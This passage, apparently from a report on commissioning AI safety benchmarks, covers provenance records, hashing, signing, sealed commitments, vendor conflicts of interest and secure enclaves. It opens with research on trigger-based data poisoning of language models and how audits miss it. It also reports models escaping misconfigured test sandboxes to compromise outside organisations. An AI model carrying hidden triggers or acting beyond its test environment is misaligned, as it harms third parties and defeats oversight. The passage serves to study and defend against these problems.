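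Draganov and colleagues had mixed results when they questioned their poisoned models directly. A second model flagged a problem in every test of a model that showed its fondness openly, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the fondness appeared only in response to a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case. The researchers recommend using such audits alongside records of where the training data came from.

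## Provenance records borrowed from software supply chains

When filters and tests can't show whether data is clean, a buyer can ask for a provenance record, a checkable account of who made the data, when they made it, what tools they used, and what they changed. Software developers already keep such records because attackers often hide harmful code in packages that other programs install automatically. One of these attacks reached Mercor in March 2026.

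### The Mercor breach

LiteLLM is a free library that connects programs to AI services. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), on 24 March attackers uploaded two harmful versions to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. They bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, probably by using a maintainer's stolen credentials. PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes, but the attackers could already have stolen passwords and cloud access keys from any computer that had run them. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code.

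Mercor was one of the victims. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. In a June statement, Mercor (2026) said that the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the impact on customer information was also very limited, because many customers use their own platforms. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. Both accounts could be right, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

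The attackers' claims go much further. Lapsus$, an extortion group, said it had taken as much as four terabytes, and it published samples that appeared to include Slack data and videos of contractors (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). *The Next Web* lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous analysis, describes it as doubtful that a 40-minute attack could have yielded so much. But the 40 minutes covers only the time the harmful packages were available, not the time the intruder had access. Copying four terabytes in six days requires only about 8 megabytes a second, so the claim is feasible, though Mercor has not confirmed it.

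Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (TechRepublic, 2026). By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, but according to a July headline, it had lost Meta as a client because of the breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), so it is unclear whether Meta has returned.

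No public source shows that the attackers took items from a safety benchmark. The closest evidence is in *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, which examined two sample files from Lapsus$. The files refer to workspaces called AIME_RUBRICS and ATHENA_HLE, the second of which the analysis says is "likely" Humanity's Last Exam. ajing (2026), a blog post based on public reports, states that all the tasks and reference answers from Mercor's own APEX benchmarks are available to buyers, but gives no sample as proof. Some of this material was already public, including the main question set of Humanity's Last Exam and the data Mercor publishes for one APEX benchmark. Exposure of unpublished questions would be more serious. Mercor's June statement doesn't mention test items.

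Attackers also target organisations that run safety tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that attackers stole a key to its paid AI services in March. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left open. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Versions fixed by a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, and a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

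Programmers use hashes to "pin" the packages they depend on: they list each package's exact hash, and the installer refuses anything else. A looser kind of pin gives only the version number. Even this helped in the LiteLLM attack. People who installed the library without choosing a version could receive the harmful one, but the official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of LiteLLM and its dependencies, used pinned versions and was unaffected.

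Version numbers were enough there because the attackers had published new versions. Version numbers fail if an attacker changes what an existing version label points to. According to ajing, attackers did this to Trivy, redirecting 76 release labels to harmful code. A hash depends on the content, so anyone who had pinned the original code by its hash would not have received the replacement.

The benchmark equivalent of a software provenance record is a hash published with every score. The hash should cover the items, the reference answers, the grader and the test environment, since a change to any of them can change the result. Readers could then tell, for example, whether two FrontierMath scores came from the same version or whether one predates Epoch AI's corrections.

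Pinning blocks good updates as well as bad ones. A developer that had pinned the original FrontierMath would have kept using its wrong answers until somebody reviewed the new version and changed the pin. The commissioner also needs to get the hash separately from the file, because if both arrive in the same email, an attacker who can replace the file can replace the hash too.

### Lists of components

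A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their suppliers, versions and relationships. When a component turns out to be harmful, an SBOM lets any organisation quickly check whether its software contains that component. Some programs included LiteLLM only because another package had installed it, so their owners may not have known it was there. In May 2026, attackers published harmful versions of more than 170 other packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. A second LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026) told users that LiteLLM didn't install the Mistral package.

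A benchmark's provenance record would list the datasets and templates its writers started from, any model that generated or translated text, the batches of annotations, the grader and the software. Suppose a commissioner had borrowed chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam for a dangerous-capability test. When FutureHouse reported errors in the exam's chemistry and biology answers, the commissioner could have used the record to find which of its own items to check. Without a record, it would have had to search for matching text and might have missed reworded questions.

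However, a contractor who secretly used a chatbot will not add it to the list.

### Signed statements about each step

A signer creates a file's digital signature from the file's hash and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key and that the file hasn't changed since.

in-toto, a framework that began at New York University, applies signatures to every step of production. The project's owner first signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys allowed to sign each one and how many signatures each needs. Whoever carries out a step then signs a statement with the hashes of the files they received and the files they produced. Before using the result, the buyer checks that the right people signed and that each step began with the files from the previous one.

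Suppose a vendor builds a safety benchmark in three steps: writing, expert review and assembly. The writer signs a file whose hash begins with 4a. The reviewer receives that file, corrects an answer and signs a new version whose hash begins with 9c. If someone at the vendor then changes a reference answer before assembly, the hash of the assembler's input no longer matches the one the reviewer signed, and the check fails. The layout could also require two reviewers to sign each file, so that a single dishonest reviewer or stolen key would not be enough to get an altered file accepted.

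SLSA, a set of security levels from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades how hard it is to fake such statements. Version 1.0, from 2023, has three levels for the build process, plus a level 0 for no guarantees. SLSA was written for software, so the right-hand column of the table is only a rough translation to benchmarks.

| Level | Software | Possible benchmark equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies a record of how it built the package, which may be unsigned | The vendor supplies the writer's ID, dates, tools and edits for each item |
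| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | The annotation platform creates and signs the record, instead of the project team |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Neither writers nor project staff can edit the record or reach the signing key |

At level 2 or above, users can reject any package that didn't come from the official build service. The attackers who released the two harmful LiteLLM versions bypassed the official process, so this check would have stopped those versions if LiteLLM had issued provenance records and its users had verified them. Attackers who controlled the official process might still have obtained a valid record.

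The comparison with software fails when a person writes the benchmark item. A build service turns source code into a program, so it can record everything that went into the result. An annotation platform can record that account 17 submitted an answer at 14:02, but not whether the person thought of it or copied it from a phone.

### Public signing logs

Anyone who signs files usually has to keep a secret key safe, possibly for years. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, avoids this by issuing certificates that last about ten minutes. The signer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate, and signs the file. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that people can add to but can't delete from unnoticed. Developers can watch the log for signatures made in their name without permission.

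The log helps people discover misuse but doesn't prevent it. Someone who steals the developer's login can still obtain a certificate. In an attack as quick as the one on LiteLLM, many users may install the file before anyone notices the log entry.

After the attack, LiteLLM began using Sigstore's tool, cosign, to sign its Docker images, which the attack had not affected. It signs them with one permanent key instead of temporary certificates, so anyone who stole the key could sign harmful images. For its PyPI packages, LiteLLM published hashes of earlier versions that it had checked against the source code.

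A vendor could put the hash of a confidential benchmark in a public log without revealing any items. But the log also shows who signed, so annotators who signed with their own accounts would expose their names or email addresses. Signing as an organisation and keeping the annotators' identities in a private record would be safer.

### Documentation for datasets

In 2018 Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which describe what a dataset contains and how people made it, information that hashes and signatures don't provide. A datasheet answers questions such as why the dataset was created, who collected it, how much those people were paid and who will maintain it. The answers are prose, which is easy for people to read but hard for software to check.

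Croissant, a machine-readable format that MLCommons introduced in 2024, describes a dataset's files, fields and licence, and can include the files' hashes. SPDX, a standard format for software bills of materials (SBOMs), gained a dataset profile the same year, with fields for how the data was collected and processed, its known biases and its confidentiality level. A commissioner could use SPDX to list a benchmark's data and software in the same document.

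Croissant has spread quickly. Hugging Face and other dataset sites generate Croissant files for hundreds of thousands of datasets, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has required one with new dataset papers since 2025. But wide adoption doesn't mean the files record much about provenance, because a program can detect the names of a dataset's columns but not who wrote the answers in them.

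Documentation that people have to write is less complete. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Public attention may encourage better documentation, or people may prefer well-documented datasets. A confidential benchmark has no public users to complain about gaps, so the commissioner would have to require full documentation in the contract.

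### A sealed commitment

A vendor that runs a private test could change it after seeing the results, for example by dropping questions that an important customer's model got wrong. Publishing the questions in advance would prevent this but ruin the test. A sealed commitment locks in the questions while keeping them secret.

Suppose the test has 1,000 items. For each one, the vendor puts the question, the options and the reference answer into a single text x, generates a secret random value r, and publishes

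c = SHA-256(r followed by x)

The vendor publishes all 1,000 hashes before testing any model. Afterwards it reveals the random value r and the item x for a sample of the items. Anyone can join r and x, compute the hash and compare it with the published one. If the vendor has changed even a comma, the hashes won't match. The random values should all have the same length, say 32 bytes, so that nobody can move characters between r and x and present a different item with the same hash.

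The random value is necessary because people can guess short texts. If the vendor published a separate hash of each reference answer in a multiple-choice test without adding r, the hashes of A, B, C and D would begin with 559aead0, df7e70e5, 6b23c0d5 and 3f39d5c3, so anyone who saw df7e70e5 would know that the answer was B. A nine-digit numerical answer is hardly safer, since a good graphics card can hash all billion possibilities in about a second. Long questions can also be guessed if the vendor wrote them from a template and changed only the name of a chemical. With 32 random bytes in front, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values to try for every guess. Each item needs its own random value, because if they all shared one, revealing it for the sample would make the rest guessable again.

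The vendor must not choose the sample, or it could reveal only items it hadn't changed. The commissioner could choose it after the test, or use a public lottery draw. If the vendor had changed 11 of the 1,000 items, a random sample of 100 would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of nearly 240. Once those items are public, they are no longer much use for testing. An outside auditor who signed a confidentiality agreement could check all 1,000 instead.

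This procedure shows that the items stayed the same, but not that the vendor calculated the score correctly. To show that too, the vendor would also have to commit to the grader's instructions before the test, and to each model's responses and the verdicts on them before anyone chose the sample. A check of the sampled items could then cover the grading as well.

### Faults the records can and can't catch

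Most of these tools protect data against unauthorised changes, while many of the faults in benchmarks are there before anyone signs the file.

| Fault | What the records can do | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters items after delivery | A hash check exposes the change | Very little, if the buyer got the hash separately |
| A vendor employee alters answers before signing | Signed steps show which account changed which answers | A change that looks like a correction |
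| A thief uses the vendor's signing key | A pinned hash blocks a replacement file | A harmful first delivery or an update that the buyer approves |
| Items leak into training data | Signed deliveries show who received copies | The copying itself |
| An annotator copies from a chatbot | The record shows the account and the time | Where the answer came from |
| A reference answer is wrong | The writer's ID helps find their other items | The error |
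| Wording gives the answer away | Writer IDs and templates help locate similar items | The clue |

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key signed this exact file, but not that the answer is correct or that a person wrote it. The same limit applies to software. In 2024 a programmer who had spent about two years earning the trust of the xz project, a widely used set of compression tools, released versions with a backdoor. The programmer was an official maintainer, so the signatures on those releases were genuine.

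Provenance records can still make faults easier to investigate. If an auditor finds a wrong answer about a toxin, the commissioner can look up everything else the same writer or reviewer worked on. If one account changed 11 reference answers shortly before delivery, and several strong models had given the original answers, the changes would be worth investigating even if every signature was valid.

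Provenance records would not have stopped the thieves from copying Mercor's files. A stolen copy has the same hash and signature as the original, so canary strings are better for tracing it. Detailed provenance records could also make a breach worse. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach* reports that the samples contained contractors' names, bank details and links to screenshots of their work. A vendor should therefore use anonymous IDs in the records it delivers and store the list linking those IDs to real people separately.

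### Evidence from software

The LiteLLM case supports pinning most strongly, but it is only one attack. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports more than 2,500 exposed organisations and 434,000 affected software pipelines. It doesn't give the number of other organisations that avoided the attack by pinning.

The main evidence for in-toto is retrospective. Its designers, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2019), reviewed 30 past attacks on software supply chains and concluded that in-toto would have prevented most of them. Their conclusion assumes that everyone had set it up properly and that the attackers would not have adapted.

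Schorlemmer and colleagues (2024) compared signing on PyPI, Hugging Face and two other sites. Nearly all packages were signed where the site required it, but few were where signing was optional. Good tools made the signatures more likely to be valid. PyPI stopped supporting an older kind of optional signature in 2023, after an audit of recent signatures couldn't find about 30% of the signing keys on the main public key servers, which left users no easy way to check signatures made with those keys. A commissioner should therefore make signatures a condition of payment and check them automatically on delivery.

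A 2021 US executive order promoted software bills of materials (SBOMs) for software that federal agencies buy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require them for most digital products from December 2027. These rules may increase the number of SBOMs, but a higher number would not be evidence that anyone uses them to stop attacks.

Cost figures are scarce, but LiteLLM's recovery gives some idea of the extra work caused by not having good records. The LiteLLM team paused new releases for about six days, hired outside investigators, and checked 40 earlier releases against the source code, finding all of them clean. Signed build records would have automated much of that checking.

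There appear to be no comparable published figures for benchmarks on how many vendors sign their data, what it costs them or whether it has prevented an attack. The computing cost would be negligible, since SHA-256 hashes for AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts would take up less than 400 kilobytes. People's time would cost more. Recording sources and edits for a test the size of WMDP, which has 4,157 questions, would cost about $6,600 if it took one extra minute per question at the $95 an hour that Mercor reportedly pays on average. That is roughly 3% of what the WMDP questions cost to write, but at ten minutes per question it would be about a third.

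## Private tests run by vendors: conflicts of interest, custody and outside review

When a vendor keeps a benchmark private, readers can't inspect its items, reference answers and provenance records as they could with a public one. They have to trust the vendor, which may be earning money from the developers whose models it ranks.

### The case for secret tests

Developers can't train on items they have never had. Truong and colleagues cite an early example of the difference this can make. GPT-4 solved ten of ten older Codeforces programming problems and none of ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

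Truong and colleagues also borrow an argument from an economic model in which an employer doesn't tell an employee how much each part of the job counts towards a bonus. If the employee dislikes risk and knows their own strengths better than the employer does, this secrecy can work better than any open scheme, because the employee spreads their effort more widely. Similarly, a developer that knew 80% of a safety score came from prompts about weapons might neglect prompts about self-harm.

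Some dangerous-capability tests have to be secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that in fields such as biosecurity, the questions and answers may be too sensitive to publish.

One might also expect secret tests to stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no sign of this in 60 language benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models score too close together to tell apart, and they measure this with an index:

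R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference. An S close to 1 means that the gap is small compared with chance variation. S was at least 0.7 in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Public and private benchmarks had similar values of S. The researchers advise against relying on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful.

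That advice may be right, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the share of saturated benchmarks, from 50% to 25%, there would be a 26% chance that at least two of the four private ones were saturated, and the study would then have found no benefit.

The index also depends on a debatable choice. To keep the largest tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n items as if it had only √n. If the top model scores 90% on a 10,000-item test and the fifth scores 86%, S is 0.47 with this adjustment and practically zero without it. When the researchers used the real item counts, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band (out of five).

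Saturation is also different from contamination. Models can all score near the top because they have learned to do the task, which secrecy can't prevent. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether secret items stay out of training data. It is more useful to a commissioner for its finding that a benchmark's age and size predicted saturation better than secrecy did, which favours large tests whose items are regularly replaced.

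### A vendor that trains and tests the same models

The main argument against private tests run by data vendors is that a company that sells a developer training data has a reason to choose test questions that suit that developer's model (Bansal and Maini, 2025, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*). Scale AI, for example, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on its SEAL leaderboards. Bansal and Maini say they don't see this bias in the SEAL rankings.

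The client wants a high score on a behaviour test, but a low score on a dangerous-capability test may spare it expensive safeguards. A vendor anxious to please would therefore grade harmful replies leniently and be strict about crediting the model with dangerous knowledge, and both would make the model look safer than it is.

Bias can also arise without any wish to please. An annotator who has spent months writing model answers in a certain style will probably prefer that style when judging. Bansal and Maini estimated the size of this effect using AI models in place of people.

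The researchers invented two vendors, Alpha and Beta. GPT-4o played all of Alpha's annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all of Beta's. The researchers chose these two models because they had almost the same rating on a public leaderboard. Each vendor wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a Mistral model on Alpha's answers (Model A) and another on Beta's (Model B). Both copies answered 805 new queries, and each vendor picked the answer it preferred for each query. The table shows the votes on 803 of those queries.

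| Judge | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Beta (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Bansal and Maini define a vendor's self-bias as

self-bias = (own votes for own model − other vendor's votes for that model) / (sum of both)

For Alpha, this is (407 − 314)/(407 + 314), or 12.9%. For Beta, it is (489 − 396)/(489 + 396), or 10.5%.

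The percentages, 12.9% and 10.5%, differ only because Model B got more votes in total. The numerator is 93 in both cases, and must be, because both vendors judged the same 803 pairs and every vote that Model A loses goes to Model B. The gap therefore can't reflect a difference between the judges, although Bansal and Maini suggest it may.

The formula also measures disagreement, which isn't necessarily bias. It would give the same result if Alpha judged perfectly and only Beta favoured its own model. A third judge who had trained neither model could have helped distinguish these cases.

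The simplest reading of the experiment is that changing the judge moved 11.6% of the votes, which is too many to be chance. It also changed the ranking. The two models were 7 points apart on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, with Alpha's votes and 81 points apart with Beta's.

The effect among human annotators could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because the tastes of thousands of people partly cancel out, whereas a single AI model has one style and may favour its own writing. Developers also buy data from several vendors, which dilutes each one's style. But real vendors give annotators style guides that make their judgements more alike. The experiment also assumed that the vendors kept test questions and templates out of the training data, and a real vendor might not.

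The judges in this experiment chose whichever answer they preferred. Annotators on a behaviour test apply a written policy, so their taste matters less, though borderline replies still depend on judgement. On a multiple-choice test like WMDP, taste can affect which questions the vendor writes but not how answers are marked.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath's funding is separate from the later discovery of its many wrong answers. As the commissioner, OpenAI had a conflict of interest because it paid for the test and then used it to promote its own model.

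Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's support. In December, OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model, which scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch disclosed the support on the same day, according to Fortune (2025). Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's support, and an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong.

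Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors couldn't get the same access unless OpenAI agreed.

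Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Besiroglu said that the contract barred Epoch from disclosing the funding or the data access until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch also acknowledged that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, even without naming the company. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work.

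Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and OpenAI's side denied using them to guide o3's development. But the protection against this was weak. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that the agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal. Epoch was still finalising the holdout set when it published its explanation, after o3's score was public.

A developer can gain from having the answers even if it never trains on them. Suppose it tests 20 equally good versions of a model on all 300 problems and reports the best result. If each version can really solve 25%, the best one will score about 5 points too high by luck. An error of that size could move a model across a threshold on a safety test, though it is far too small to explain o3's lead over earlier models.

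A holdout of 50 problems is too small to reveal such an advantage, because if a model scores about 25%, a gap of up to 13 points between those problems and the other 250 could be chance. OpenAI's mathematicians could also solve the holdout problems, since they would have the questions. A developer that pays for a safety test should therefore leave both the questions and the answers with somebody else.

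### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A vendor's interests can also change after a commissioner hires it. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on Meta's own AI. *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (Axios, 2025) describes the shares as non-voting. Scale's other customers included Meta's competitors, who worried that Meta would learn about their plans.

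OpenAI's chief financial officer first said the company would keep working with Scale, while Google, Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to distance themselves (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out that work. Its spokesperson told Metz (2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*) that the phase-out had begun before Meta's deal with Scale because OpenAI needed more specialised data, so Meta's investment may not have been the main reason.

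Scale AI tried to reassure its customers. Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information. Its new chief executive, Jason Droege, promised in a letter that Scale would remain "model-agnostic" and keep building "unbiased leaderboards".

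These promises cover Meta's access to information more than Scale's incentives. Meta can't vote its shares, but it gains if Scale does well, and Scale gains from Meta's orders. There appears to be no published evidence that Scale's rankings favour Meta's models, but outsiders would have trouble finding any because the questions are private.

Scale still does both kinds of work. In November 2026 it released a legal benchmark with a Singapore government agency, testing 19 models on 1,860 scenarios (Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). Writing for Scale in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) says that the data used to train and test leading models reveals where American AI capabilities are heading. By the same reasoning, a competitor that owned half of the vendor would learn a lot from that data.

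A commissioner can prepare for a sale of the vendor by requiring notice of any change in ownership and keeping the right to move the test elsewhere. Even if the commissioner takes back its files, the vendor's staff may still remember the questions.

### One vendor used by three laboratories

Irregular is a startup that tests AI models' hacking abilities for leading developers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and compromised outside organisations.

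The tests that OpenAI (2026) describes should have run in isolation, but Irregular misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. In one exercise, the fictional target's name also matched a real website's domain. Laboratories had turned off their models' safeguards to measure raw ability, so the network settings were the main barrier left.

The arrangement was also slow to reveal the mistake. The earliest incidents Anthropic found dated from April, according to The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), and Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. Automatically trying to open an outside web page before each test would have exposed the fault in seconds. Irregular could have avoided the name clash by using a domain ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no real website can have it.

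These faults may also have affected the scores. A model with internet access could look up a solution and seem more capable than it is, or waste effort on the wrong target and seem less capable. The laboratories would need to review records of the affected runs to know which happened.

*The Next Web* argues that the real danger is concentration, because so many laboratories depend on one small company. Suppose any vendor has a 5% chance per year of making such a mistake. If three laboratories use three independent vendors, the chance that all three are affected in the same year is 1 in 8,000. If they share a vendor, it is 1 in 20. The average number of affected laboratories is the same in both cases, but when they share a vendor, a mistake affects all three at once and leaves no unaffected laboratory for comparison.

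Irregular paused the evaluations and then cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment process, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). When a shared vendor stops work, all its clients lose that testing at the same time. But a shared vendor can also fix a fault once for all its clients, and its results are easier to compare.

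*The Next Web* somewhat overstates its case by including a breach of Hugging Face that OpenAI says was separate. Brundage and colleagues still recommend a larger pool of auditors, partly to avoid a single point of failure. Until that larger pool exists, a commissioner could pay another security firm to inspect the vendor's environment and repeat a few of its tests.

### Openness, separation and outside auditors

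Truong and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers keep the questions, answers and thresholds secret but publish the design. For example, the College Board keeps current questions for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards agency NIST tests face-recognition software on hidden images and publishes its protocols and results. Scale publishes much less about the design of its SEAL leaderboards.

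The equivalent of the SAT studies for a behaviour test would be evidence that models with better grades produce fewer harmful replies in ordinary use. Outsiders could then judge whether the test measured something worthwhile, but not whether the vendor had treated every model fairly. Fairness is less of a concern with NIST because it is a government agency and doesn't compete with the companies it tests.

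Separating sales from evaluation addresses the conflict more directly. Bansal and Maini compare this to banks, which have to keep some divisions from sharing information. A data vendor could use different writers, annotators and managers for its tests and its training data. That should reduce the shared taste that Bansal and Maini simulated in their experiment, but the same owners would still profit from both businesses.

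A stricter rule would stop vendors from ranking any developer that buys their data. This would be hard for a company like Mercor, which earns most of its revenue from such developers. Brundage and colleagues discuss limiting the share of an auditor's fees that comes from any one client. Other industries typically set this limit at 10% or 15%. With a 10% limit, an auditor would need at least ten clients, and there may not be ten leading developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may need to be higher.

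Disclosing clients is easier, and Bansal and Maini want evaluators to publish a statement of their financial interests. *IBIB* (2026) discloses that its authors all work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and that the eleven outside systems they rank include several from competitors. It also calls a private test "unfalsifiable by the reader". Readers then know to be sceptical of the scores, but not how far to adjust them.

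AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent testers, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the tester. If this reading is correct, a company controlled by Meta could test OpenAI's models and comply with the standard by disclosing that control. Bak-Coleman also criticises the standard's employment check for missing recent jobs and pending job offers.

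An outside auditor could read the secret questions under a confidentiality agreement, recheck a sample of labels, and look for signs that the vendor had favoured its clients. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, that people wait before moving between the auditor and that company, and that payment not depend on the findings.

Even an auditor who meets these conditions may want to be invited back. Bak-Coleman recognises this problem, as do Brundage and colleagues, who call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they assess. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what testers can publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A contract could let a developer remove specific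 technical secrets from a report, but not unfavourable findings.

Another option is to publish questions after the vendor has stopped using them. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose replacing a fixed share of the questions each round so that the old ones can be published. Outsiders could then check them for errors and favouritism. Replacing a tenth of a test like WMDP would cost about $21,000 per round at its original price per question. Questions too dangerous to publish would still need an auditor.

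### Secure hardware that hides the prompts and the model

None of these measures stops a developer from seeing the prompts when the model runs on the developer's servers. The evaluator could run the model instead, but developers rarely hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep both the prompts and the weights secret by running the test inside a secure enclave.

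An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip uses secret numbers from the factory to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. This check, known as attestation, lets the evaluator and the developer confirm what software is running before they send it anything.

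The test then goes as follows:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the code that analyses the responses.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it with the agreed software. Whoever does this can turn the enclave off, but gets no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for the signed hash of its software and compare it with the one they expect.
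4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to work with.
5. Each uploads its real files through an encrypted connection, along with its code. Either can black out secret parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code and decides whether to approve it. A program checks that the blacked-out parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
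7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever of them they agreed should receive it.

Google tried this with its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model and AILuminate prompts that no model had processed. The nonprofit AVERI encrypted the prompts and judged the responses. In another pilot, Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts. Trask and colleagues report no scores from either pilot, so the pilots are evidence that the procedure works but not that it changes results. They put the computing overhead below 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles.

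The pilots used a small model on a single graphics chip. The researchers have not yet tried the method on the many linked machines that the largest models would need.

The evaluator also still has to trust several companies. An enclave's secrecy depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not working together to break it. In the AVERI pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that verified the attestation. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, because running Gemini on open-source software alone would have taken too much engineering work. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash.

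AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, the company it was hiding the prompts from. This arrangement was better than sending the prompts through an ordinary API, where the developer could accidentally record them. Using another company's cloud and an independent verification service would reduce how much AVERI had to trust Google, but AVERI would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

An enclave hides the prompts from the developer but not from the vendor that wrote them. If that vendor also sells training data to the developer, it still has a conflict of interest. The enclave also can't detect a wrong reference answer or prove that the model the developer uploaded is the one its customers use.

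### What BenchRisk adds for a buyer

McGregor and colleagues turned their review of 26 benchmarks into a scoring system called BenchRisk, which can help a buyer decide what to ask. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them. Each of these faults has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1. Each precaution reduces one or both, and the benchmark earns points for the resulting reduction in risk.

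For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting how often they can run it cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gets 0.56 points. BenchRisk converts the points into scores from 0 to 100 for five qualities, including correctness and longevity (how well a benchmark stays reliable over time).

AILuminate scored 75 for longevity and the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, scored 52. None of the others scored above 28. The scoring system partly explains this gap, because many of its precautions for longevity involve confidentiality. McGregor and colleagues also looked at how quickly scores rose on seven benchmarks. Scores rose more slowly on the private ARC-AGI test than on the others until mid-2024, but they consider the sample far too small to draw a conclusion.

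The most effective precaution BenchRisk lists against prompts secretly written by AI is for the benchmark's creators to write every prompt themselves, without data vendors or anonymous crowd workers. A commissioner that hires a vendor to write prompts loses the points BenchRisk awards for this, but can recover some by checking whether any model that helped write the prompts does unusually well, and dropping the prompts that favour it.

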